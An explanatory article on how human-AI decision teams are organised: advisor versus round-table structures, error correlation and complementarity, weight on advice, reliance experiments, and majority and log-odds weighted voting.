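# Human-AI decision teams: how to organise them and how to weight human and AI votes

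## How people and AI systems can decide together

In a human-AI decision team, one or more people and one or more AI systems combine their judgements to make a decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whom a firm should hire or which film clip is fake. Someone has to settle in advance who makes the final decision and how much each opinion counts. Anita Williams Woolley, a professor of organisational behaviour quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, regards this as a design problem, and a more useful one than humans versus AI.

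Human-AI decision teams have two basic structures. In a round table, human and AI members each give a judgement, and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or an average, combines the judgements into the decision, so no member has the final say. In an assistant structure, the AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. The person chooses how much weight to give the advice, and may follow it entirely in one case and ignore it in the next.

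The literature has no settled names for the assistant structure and the round table. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the assistant structure "AI-as-advisor" in *Beyond AI advice*, and organisation scholars often call the round table an "ensemble" or "aggregation". Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the label "Roundtable Mode" in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, but for an AI agent that sits in on a video call and can speak at any time, not for a way of counting votes.

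Berger and colleagues say the assistant structure is the dominant way to deploy predictive AI alongside experts, and research tends to use it too. Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experimental studies in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*. In 18 of them, the person accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and made the final decision. The AI advised others in 32 studies and managed others in two. These counts reflect laboratory research more than workplace practice, since games were the most common field of application and 34 of the studies paired one person with one AI.

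### Parallel work, sequential work and the last word

Phanish Puranam, who studies organisation design at the business school INSEAD, drew a finer map in 2021. He treats a person and an algorithm that produce a decision together as a small organisation, and asks how it divides its work. His answer has two dimensions, which he also explained to general readers in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Should Humans Collaborate With AI?*. The work can run in parallel, so that both outputs matter directly to the result, or in sequence, so that one output feeds into the other and only the later one matters directly. Independently of that, the person and the algorithm can perform the same task or different tasks. For a doctor and an AI that look for tumours, the four combinations might be these:

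| | Same task | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel | Both judge every scan, and a rule combines the two verdicts | The AI reads the scan while the doctor examines the patient, and a rule combines the findings |
| In sequence | The AI judges the scan, then the doctor judges it again and decides | The AI marks suspicious spots, and the doctor decides what they are |

The round table belongs in the top left cell. The assistant structure belongs in the bottom row, but its column depends on what the doctor does. If she reads the scan herself, she repeats the AI's task. If she only checks whether the AI's verdict looks sound, she performs a different task, so *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) classes this gatekeeping as specialisation. The distinction matters because a doctor who only checks verdicts doesn't provide a second reading of the scan.

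Puranam also says that decision rights, meaning the power to accept or reject another's output, can be treated as going last in a sequence. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" therefore sets when the person acts, without determining how much influence they have. For example, a doctor who has the final say but accepts every AI recommendation doesn't change any outcomes.

The AI can also decide last. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (2018), a mathematical study of agents who decide one after another, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people and machines can be combined provided the machine has the last word. In the paper's model, an AI with little random error works well as an adviser to a human decision-maker, but an AI with more random error than the person may do better deciding last. This result contradicts the intuition that the better judge should decide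 last, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how people distort probabilities.

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier sorted the possibilities into three categories:

- Full delegation, in which people hand the decision to the AI.
- Sequential hybrids, which run either from AI to human or from human to AI.
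- Aggregation, in which a rule combines human and AI decisions.

The assistant structure is an AI-to-human sequential hybrid, and the round table is a form of aggregation. Full delegation is neither, because no person's judgement of the case enters the result. Shrestha and colleagues base their framework on five differences between human and AI decision-making: how specific the space of possible solutions must be, how easily people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are to compare, how fast the decision is made, and how reliably the process can be replicated.

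Some arrangements combine features of both structures. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes the confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides only if they disagree.

### Why combining opinions can help

Suppose doctors have to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Each doctor's accuracy, the share of cases they get right, is 75%, and an AI's is 85%. Over 800 cases, one doctor answers 600 correctly and the AI 680.

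What they can achieve together depends on where their errors fall. The simplest assumption is independence: an error by the AI on a given case makes an error by the doctor on that case neither more nor less likely. Multiplying the percentages then divides the 800 cases like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 510 | 90 |
| Doctor wrong | 170 | 30 |

By disagreeing with the AI, the doctor can add at most the 90 correct answers in the top right cell. An arbiter who could always tell which of the two was right would get 770 cases right, or 96%. Real errors often overlap more than this. Error correlation is the degree to which team members are wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance. At the extreme, all 120 of the AI's errors are among the doctor's 200. The top right cell is then empty, and no method of choosing between the two answers can do better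 than the AI's 85%.

A team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than its best member alone. Here that means scoring above 85%, so improving on the doctors' 75% is not enough. One doctor and one AI cannot achieve this by simple voting. They disagree on 260 of the 800 cases, and equal votes leave all of those tied. If one member's vote counts for more, the team always gives that member's answer.

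Adding a second doctor allows the team to decide by majority vote. If errors are independent, both doctors are right on 450 cases, and their two votes decide the outcome whatever the AI answers. They disagree on 300 cases, where the AI casts the deciding vote and is right on 255. On the remaining 50 cases, both doctors are wrong and outvote the AI. The team is therefore right on 705 cases, or 88%, which is better than any of the three members alone, because two members who are right outvote one who is wrong.

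A member's weight is the number by which their vote is multiplied before the votes are added up. In the count above, every weight was 1. If the AI's vote had a weight of 3, it would outvote the two doctors even when both disagreed with it, and the team's accuracy would fall back to the AI's own 85%. A more accurate member can therefore have too much weight or too little. If members err independently, the best weight for each is ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the member's accuracy.

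Weights can also vary from case to case with each member's confidence. This works if the confidence is calibrated, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* that people less accurate than an AI can still improve the joint decisions if the people and the AI find different cases hard and the confidence of both is well calibrated. A single doctor who is confident in an answer could then break the deadlock with an AI that is unsure.

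Numerical estimates, such as a price or the size of a tumour, follow an exact identity, which Choudhary and colleagues use to explain ensembles. Let t be the true value, xᵢ the estimate of member i, and c the average of all n estimates. Then

(c − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

When a group averages its members' estimates, the squared error of that average equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their estimates from the group's average. If a pole is 5 metres long and two people guess 4 and 6 metres, their average squared error is 1 and their diversity is 1, so the average of their guesses has no error.

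More diversity is not always better. In an example from Choudhary and colleagues, the true value is 5 metres. Guesses of 5 and 6 metres average 5.5, a squared error of 0.25. Guesses of 8 and 6 metres are more diverse, but they average 7, a squared error of 4. In both pairs, the better guess is closer than the average. The identity guarantees only that the average's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual guesses. That is useful when no one can tell in advance who the best member is, but it is a weak guarantee if someone can.

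The 88% in the medical example also depends on the assumption that the two doctors err independently, which is questionable because doctors share textbooks and training. Berger and colleagues note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that recent research finds people's decisions tend to correlate more with those of other people than with those of machines. This is also an argument for adding an AI to a group of people.

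The order of work can also make human and AI errors correlated. If a doctor sees the AI's answer before forming her own, her errors are no longer independent of the AI's. Choudhary and colleagues therefore advise that neither side see the other's judgement before making its own, and suggest that a third person combine the two by a rule. In the assistant structure, the person normally sees the AI's advice and has to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues hold that people do this poorly, both following the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) and rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

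Complementarity has been hard to achieve. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, also describe complementarity as rarely observed so far. Most teams have missed much of what they could gain from human and AI errors cancelling out.

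### What each side knows

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the different errors of people and AI systems to differences in information and capability. An AI that diagnoses from X-rays uses only the image, while a radiologist may also talk to the patient and read the medical record. Even when given identical information, a person and a model process it differently, and a model may detect variations too small for a person to notice. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from tabular data, and participants saw its estimate together with a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. This extra information helped the pairs achieve better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone.

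Choudhary and colleagues build a theory on the first source. They distinguish digital data, which an AI can train on and people can also consult, from data that only people can access. In hiring, the résumé is digital data. Their examples of data that only people can access are what a candidate said in an interview, body language and facial expressions, which a manager may use without being aware of it.

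The distinction matters because of a family of mathematical results, the universal approximation theorems. Given enough data and computing power, some neural network exists that no other predictor restricted to the same data can beat. In theory, then, people can contribute lasting accuracy only through information that the network does not have. Three cases follow:

- Digital data are too scarce for the AI to do better than guessing, as in forecasting sales of a new product. The AI adds nothing to a human group.
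- Digital data are plentiful and people know nothing of value beyond them, as in continuously adjusted pricing. People add nothing to the AI.
- Both kinds of data are adequate, as in recruitment. A mixed team is then likely to beat both an all-human and an all-AI team.

"Adequate" here means only that each side is somewhat better than chance. Choudhary and colleagues call this condition necessary but not sufficient, and the medical example shows why. If the two doctors were each right in only 55% of cases, an equal vote with the 85% AI would be right in about 72%, far below the AI alone. Choudhary and colleagues also concede that the theorems show only that a suitable network exists, and that finding it may take too many resources, which leaves people some role even in the second case.

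Since 2023, the line between data that AI can use and data that only people can use has moved. Choudhary and colleagues left generative AI out of their theory, but Johnson and colleagues built an agent on a generative model that follows a spoken discussion in real time. It is now technically possible for AI to use what a candidate says in an interview. Privacy rules may still prevent this, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, or nobody may have recorded the conversation.

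### Questions of fact and questions of goals

Accuracy, error correlation and complementarity only make sense for questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous, which a biopsy can reveal. Whether a frail patient should have a risky operation may not have one, even when everyone agrees on the odds, because the answer depends on how the patient values a longer life against months of recovery. A team can't weight its members' votes on such a question by how often they have been right.

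Most experiments concern the first kind. Of the 54 studies Hughes and Habli examined, 52 gave people tasks with definite answers and 29 gave them tasks without, such as planning; many included both. None had people and AI negotiate from deliberately opposed positions, so the evidence on human-AI teams is about members who share a goal.

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on strategic decisions in firms, treats an AI as another member of the organisation and separates its error profile, the pattern of its mistakes, from its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how desirable they are. Training and built-in constraints determine the utility function, which may differ from the organisation's goals or be unclear even to the AI's designers.

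Poor accuracy and different goals can be hard to tell apart from outside, even in a yes-or-no case with a correct answer. For example, designers can set a diagnostic model to accept many false alarms in order to miss few tumours. The model will then vote "yes" more often than a doctor who worries about needless surgery, and counting their disagreements will not show whether the model is less accurate or weighs the two mistakes differently. It is sensible to give a vote less weight for poor accuracy, but when goals differ, someone has to decide whose goals should prevail. A company board that gave an AI a vote on strategy would have to make that decision before it counted any votes.

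## The AI as assistant: how advice becomes a decision

In the assistant structure, the decision-maker weighs the AI's opinion mentally, without setting an explicit weight. Researchers can still measure that weight afterwards if they record what the person thought before seeing the advice.

In the standard experiment on advice-taking, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a person gives an initial answer, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used this design with 348 participants, who predicted such things as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants stated their confidence, read an AI's prediction with its reasons, and then predicted again.

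Outside the laboratory, people often skip the first step. The advice appears together with the case, and the person forms only one judgement. If a doctor then agrees with the AI, nobody can tell whether it persuaded her or whether she would have given the same answer anyway.

### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the influence of advice with a ratio called weight on advice:

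weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor first estimates that a tumour measures 20 mm, sees an AI estimate of 30 mm, and settles on 23 mm. She has moved 3 of the 10 millimetres towards the AI's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she settled halfway, and 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. The weight is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate. It is below 0 if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she moves past it.

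Her final estimate is a weighted average of the two opinions: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23. A round table could compute the same average by a fixed rule.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how a rational person would weight an AI's advice against her own estimate. If the errors in both are independent and centred on zero, the best weight on the advice is r/(1 + r), where r is the error variance of her estimate divided by that of the advice. If the AI's error variance is a third of hers, r is 3 and the weight is 0.75. But she has to guess r, so the weight depends on how precise she believes the AI to be.

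Liu and Sinchaisri review decades of experiments with human advisers, which found that people revise their first estimates only partially after receiving advice, a habit known as egocentric discounting. In Liu and Sinchaisri's own online game, 69 participants made forecasts for a city, and when two AI systems advised them, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the first forecasts were.

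### Telling good advice from bad

On a yes-or-no question, a doctor must either keep her answer or switch to the AI's. In the medical example, she and the AI agree on 540 of the 800 cases, and the advice changes nothing in those cases as long as she never abandons an answer the AI shares. Of the other 260, the AI is right on 170 and the doctor on 90.

Let a be the chance that she switches to the AI's answer when it is right, and b the chance that she switches when it is wrong. Her final accuracy is then

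0.6375 + 0.1125(1 − b) + 0.2125a

The first term is the share of cases in which both were right from the start, the second is the share in which she rightly keeps her answer, and the third is the share in which she rightly gives it up. Over-reliance is b, and under-reliance is 1 − a. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that fits this formula: people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and must act accordingly.

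| How the doctor treats contrary advice | a | b | Right answers out of 800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 600 | 75% |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 640 | 80% |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 680 | 85% |
| Follows it more often when it is right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 717 | 90% |
| Spots bad advice well but rarely switches | 0.5 | 0.1 | 676 | 84.5% |

If she can't tell good advice from bad, a equals b and the formula becomes 0.75 + 0.10a. Trusting the AI more then raises her accuracy from her own 75% towards the AI's 85%, but never beyond it. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, she reaches about 90%, even though she accepts 36 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 17 right ones. The doctor in the last row is better at spotting bad advice, but she is slightly less accurate than the AI because she rejects 85 correct answers.

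The doctor beats the AI only if the errors she catches outnumber the correct answers she rejects, so 90(1 − b) must exceed 170(1 − a). If she catches half of the AI's errors on the cases she had judged correctly, she must reject less than about 26% of its correct contrary advice. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and nothing else changed, that limit would fall to about 8%. A better AI therefore makes the team more accurate but makes complementarity harder to achieve.

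### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis mostly tests the assistant structure. It expresses differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be compared.

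Human-AI combinations outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. For decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, the shortfall was 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, combinations beat the better of the two by 0.19, but there were so few of these results that the gain could have been due to chance.

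Results also differed sharply according to who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. One research team, whose work the meta-analysis covers, found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
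| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would get the hotel result if they followed the AI in about 78% of disagreements without any idea of when it was right, since 0.55 + 0.18 × 0.78 is 0.69. Random switching can't explain the bird result, because it never makes a team more accurate than its better member. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, but their data do not test this hypothesis directly.

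The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that they predate frontier language models and mostly involve systems that sort cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which hints that the losses might be fading.

Newer evidence doesn't support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the effect sizes allow that second comparison, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and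 the human checks on the agents' work were small. Even so, this analysis and the earlier one found the same direction for both effects, despite sharing almost no studies.

### Which advice people follow

Some teams do far better than these averages. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted two AI agents as teammates for each game. On one kind of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer. They were right 42.8% of the time before the advice and 81.7% after it. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and a judge who always knew which agent to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time.

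The players failed to adopt a correct AI answer (under-reliance) in only 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7%. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the agents repeated the team's wrong answer. An AI adviser that repeats a person's mistake can therefore do more harm than one that gives no answer, because the agreement looks like confirmation.

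On the other kind of question, the agents could answer by themselves unless the team had muted them. Muting sets an agent's weight to zero for the rest of the game, and the team has to decide whether to mute without knowing what the agent will answer next. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than a team with perfect foresight would have made them.

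Several features of the tournament favoured good judgement. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI systems have different weaknesses, and a trivia player can probably recognise many answers that she couldn't recall. The players also saw when the agents were right or wrong. When the two agents disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether the AI was right about a patient, or never learn.

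People can also reject good advice because of what it implies. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true. They showed a fictitious AI's verdict beside each statement, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Roughly half the participants saw an AI with 89% accuracy, and the others saw one with 54%. When the AI called a statement a lie, participants placed their own judgement 19 points closer to "true" on average. When it called a statement true, they placed theirs only 5 points closer to "lie".

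The more confident the AI's verdict that someone was lying, the further people's answers were from it. The scale may explain part of this, since the sliders started at the midpoint and a cautious answer is furthest from an extreme verdict. But how far people departed from "true" verdicts did not vary with confidence, which suggests that the accusation itself mattered. Loconte and colleagues point to people's tendency to overestimate their ability to detect lies, their habit of assuming honesty, and the social cost of calling someone a liar.

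These corrections made the accurate AI's results worse. Loconte and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the judgements separated lies from truths. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. With the weak AI, people scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the AI's 0.54.

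Radiologists have shown the opposite weakness, over-reliance on AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. The experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so the experiment did not measure how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions in clinics.

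Whether people trust AI too much or too little thus depends on the task, on the order in which they see information, and on what following the advice would commit them to.

### Asking for the person's answer first

Designers can require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt the uncritical acceptance of automated advice, known as automation bias. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce this bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three such techniques failed in a study of 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective techniques frustrating or cumbersome.

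The order in which people see information matters because what they see first anchors their opinion. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries influenced people most when they came first, and much less when people had already read other users' reviews. People also defend views they have already formed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in the initial answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a contrary AI recommendation.

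This resistance lowers b, but it can also lower a. If it moved the doctor from a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 to a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, she would make 18 fewer wrong switches but also 34 fewer right ones, and her accuracy would fall from about 90% to 88%.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 doctors, grading diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point scale. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI went first. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract, so neither order showed complementarity.

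Doctors in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced its analysis anyway.

Even if asking first doesn't improve accuracy, a hospital needs the initial answer to calculate a and b, and so to tell whether its doctors' corrections help.

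### Showing confidence and giving explanations

A confidence score should help the person choose when to follow the AI. It raises a and lowers b only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026) cites research in which people often trusted predictions with high scores and rejected those with low ones. A high score on a wrong prediction will then mislead them.

In the trivia tournaments, teams that relied on confidence scores to revise their answers were right only 52.3% of the time. Different developers had built the agents, and 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. In the trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty made them more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had advised them to accept. Pharmacists who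 were not shown this information tended to rely on the AI too much. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a finding that displaying confidence helps people adjust their trust but does not by itself improve joint decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of confidence scores in their 2024 meta-analysis.

The evidence on explanations is more mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one linked explanations to larger gains over people alone. That link is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but participants were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone.

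One reason may be that checking takes effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation that points to a visible fracture on an X-ray meets this condition, but one that lists the statistical importance of 20 blood values probably doesn't.

The format also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model:

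| AI output | Change in accuracy against no AI | Doctors' answer matched a correct AI diagnosis | Doctors' answer matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because results varied with whether the AI's explanation was correct, though this made little difference with step-by-step reasoning. The matches resemble a and b but aren't the same, because the radiologists gave no initial answer and might have reached some of the diagnoses unaided. Seeing the reasoning rather than only the diagnosis led doctors to agree more often with correct diagnoses, but didn't make them noticeably better at catching wrong ones. The list seems to have drawn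 doctors towards its first entry even when that entry was wrong.

Part of the 12.2-point difference arose because the AI was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the other two formats after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues included only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this left fewer cases in which the AI could make a difference. The AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

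An AI can discuss its advice as well as explain it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted graduate admissions and debated individual points with an AI that could revise its suggestion. They made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than with conventional explanations. The researchers deliberately picked cases on which people and the AI disagreed, so the benefit is likely to be smaller across ordinary cases, where the two mostly agree.

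### What the person adds and what it costs

The assistant structure lets the decision-maker use context that the AI lacks and veto its advice. In the trivia tournaments, one agent answering on its own gave "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. Its team could mute it afterwards but couldn't take the answer back. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that where rare errors have extremely serious consequences, it may be worth keeping a person in the process even if the AI is more accurate on average, as long as the person reduces the number of those errors. Most experiments report average accuracy, which doesn't measure this benefit.

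The structure also gives the decision to one identifiable person, so there are no tied votes, and patients and colleagues know whom to ask for reasons. Whether that person should answer for the AI's mistakes is a separate legal and moral question.

However, every case takes up a person's time. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each. People who use the same AI also give its advice different weights. Gor and colleagues found that some of the strongest trivia teams relied on their agents too little and some of the weakest relied on them too much, so a patient's diagnosis may depend on how the doctor on duty feels about AI.

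The largest loss is the accuracy a person could gain from the AI's advice but doesn't. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. With a = b in the formula, the doctors captured about an eighth of what they would have gained by copying the model.

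Organisations may not notice such losses. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that many overestimate how well their existing systems work. She says randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the combination can show which is best. In the medical example, a hospital that only compared doctors with and without AI would see the rise from 75% to 80% and call it a success, without learning that the AI alone would have reached 85%.

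## The round table: equal votes and votes weighted by accuracy

The simplest rule for a round table gives each member one vote and adopts the answer that most members chose. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives the conditions under which a majority is more accurate than its individual members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two assumptions about the voters:

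- Independence: the voters' errors are independent, as in the medical example.
- Competence: all voters have the same accuracy, and it is above 50%.

If both assumptions hold, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem covers only groups with an odd number of voters, which can't tie. Doctors who are each right in 75% of cases would achieve the following:

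| Number of doctors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 75% | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Three doctors voting together are almost as accurate as the 85% AI, and five are more accurate.

Each vote is like a coin toss that lands on the correct answer 75% of the time. In three tosses, wrong answers can easily outnumber right ones. Over many tosses, the share of right answers settles near 75% and is very unlikely to drop below half. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also state that if each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups are wrong more often.

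The theorem's least realistic conclusion is that a group's accuracy approaches 100% as it adds voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this conclusion is untenable, mainly because voters who share evidence and training also share mistakes.

### Two doctors and an AI with equal votes

A team of doctors and an AI doesn't meet the assumption of equal accuracy, so the theorem says nothing about whether its majority beats its best member. The earlier count of 800 cases, in which the AI decided whenever the two doctors disagreed, can be written as a formula for any AI. If the AI's accuracy is q, the majority's accuracy is

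0.5625 + 0.375q

With the 85% AI, this gives 88.1%, the same 88% as before. If the hospital installs a new version of the AI that is right in 95% of cases, the majority's accuracy rises to 91.9%, but the AI alone would be more accurate. The doctors overrule the AI only when both disagree with it, which corrects a mistake in 2.8% of all cases and introduces one in 5.9%.

The majority and the AI are equally accurate when q is 0.90. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) shows that the best of three members is more accurate alone than the majority if that member's odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) exceed the product of the other two members' odds. A doctor who is right in 75% of cases has odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the product for two such doctors is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the odds of an AI with 90% accuracy.

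A similar comparison can guide the choice of new members. A team with equal votes has to add members two at a time to keep an odd number. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One*, prove that two new members improve the majority if the product of their odds is greater than the odds of every existing member. Suppose a panel of three doctors adds the 85% AI and a trainee who is right in 60% of cases. The new members' odds are 5.67 and 1.5, and the product, 8.5, is greater than each doctor's odds of 3. The panel's accuracy rises from 84% to 89%, even though the trainee is less accurate than any of the doctors.

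### Deriving the best weights

Equal votes ignore what the team knows about its members' accuracy. Shapley and Grofman illustrate the loss with a group of five, two of whom are right in 90% of cases and three in 60%:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the two best members decides | 90.0% |
| Majority with equal votes | 87.7% |
| Majority in which each of the two best members has three times the weight of the others | 92.7% |

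Under the weighted rule, the two best members decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, the other three break the tie by majority. The weaker members are useful here because their votes affect the outcome only in that case.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence, gives the best voting weights for any group. Suppose a team votes on whether a mole is cancerous.

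1. Start with the odds before anyone votes. If half of the moles are cancerous, the odds of cancer are 1.
2. Consider one vote. A member with accuracy p votes "cancer" on a share p of the cancerous moles and on a share 1 − p of the harmless ones. A "cancer" vote therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by p/(1 − p), and a "harmless" vote divides them by the same number. This step assumes that the team knows p, and that p is the same for cancerous and harmless moles.
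3. Combine the votes by multiplying the odds by the factor for each one. This step requires independence: among cancerous moles, and likewise among harmless ones, one member's mistakes must not make another's more or less likely.
4. Answer "cancer" if the final odds are above 1 and "harmless" if they are below 1. This picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule that uses only the votes can be right more often. Here the team assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.
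5. Take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and odds of 1 into 0. Each vote now adds or subtracts ln(p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the larger total wins.

The number ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds weight. Suppose both doctors, who are each 75% accurate, vote "cancer" and the AI, which is 85% accurate, votes "harmless". The odds of cancer are 3 × 3 / 5.67 = 1.59, a probability of 61%, so the team should follow the doctors. If the AI is 95% accurate, its odds of being right are 19 to 1, and the same votes give odds of cancer of 9/19, a probability of 32%, so the team should follow the AI.

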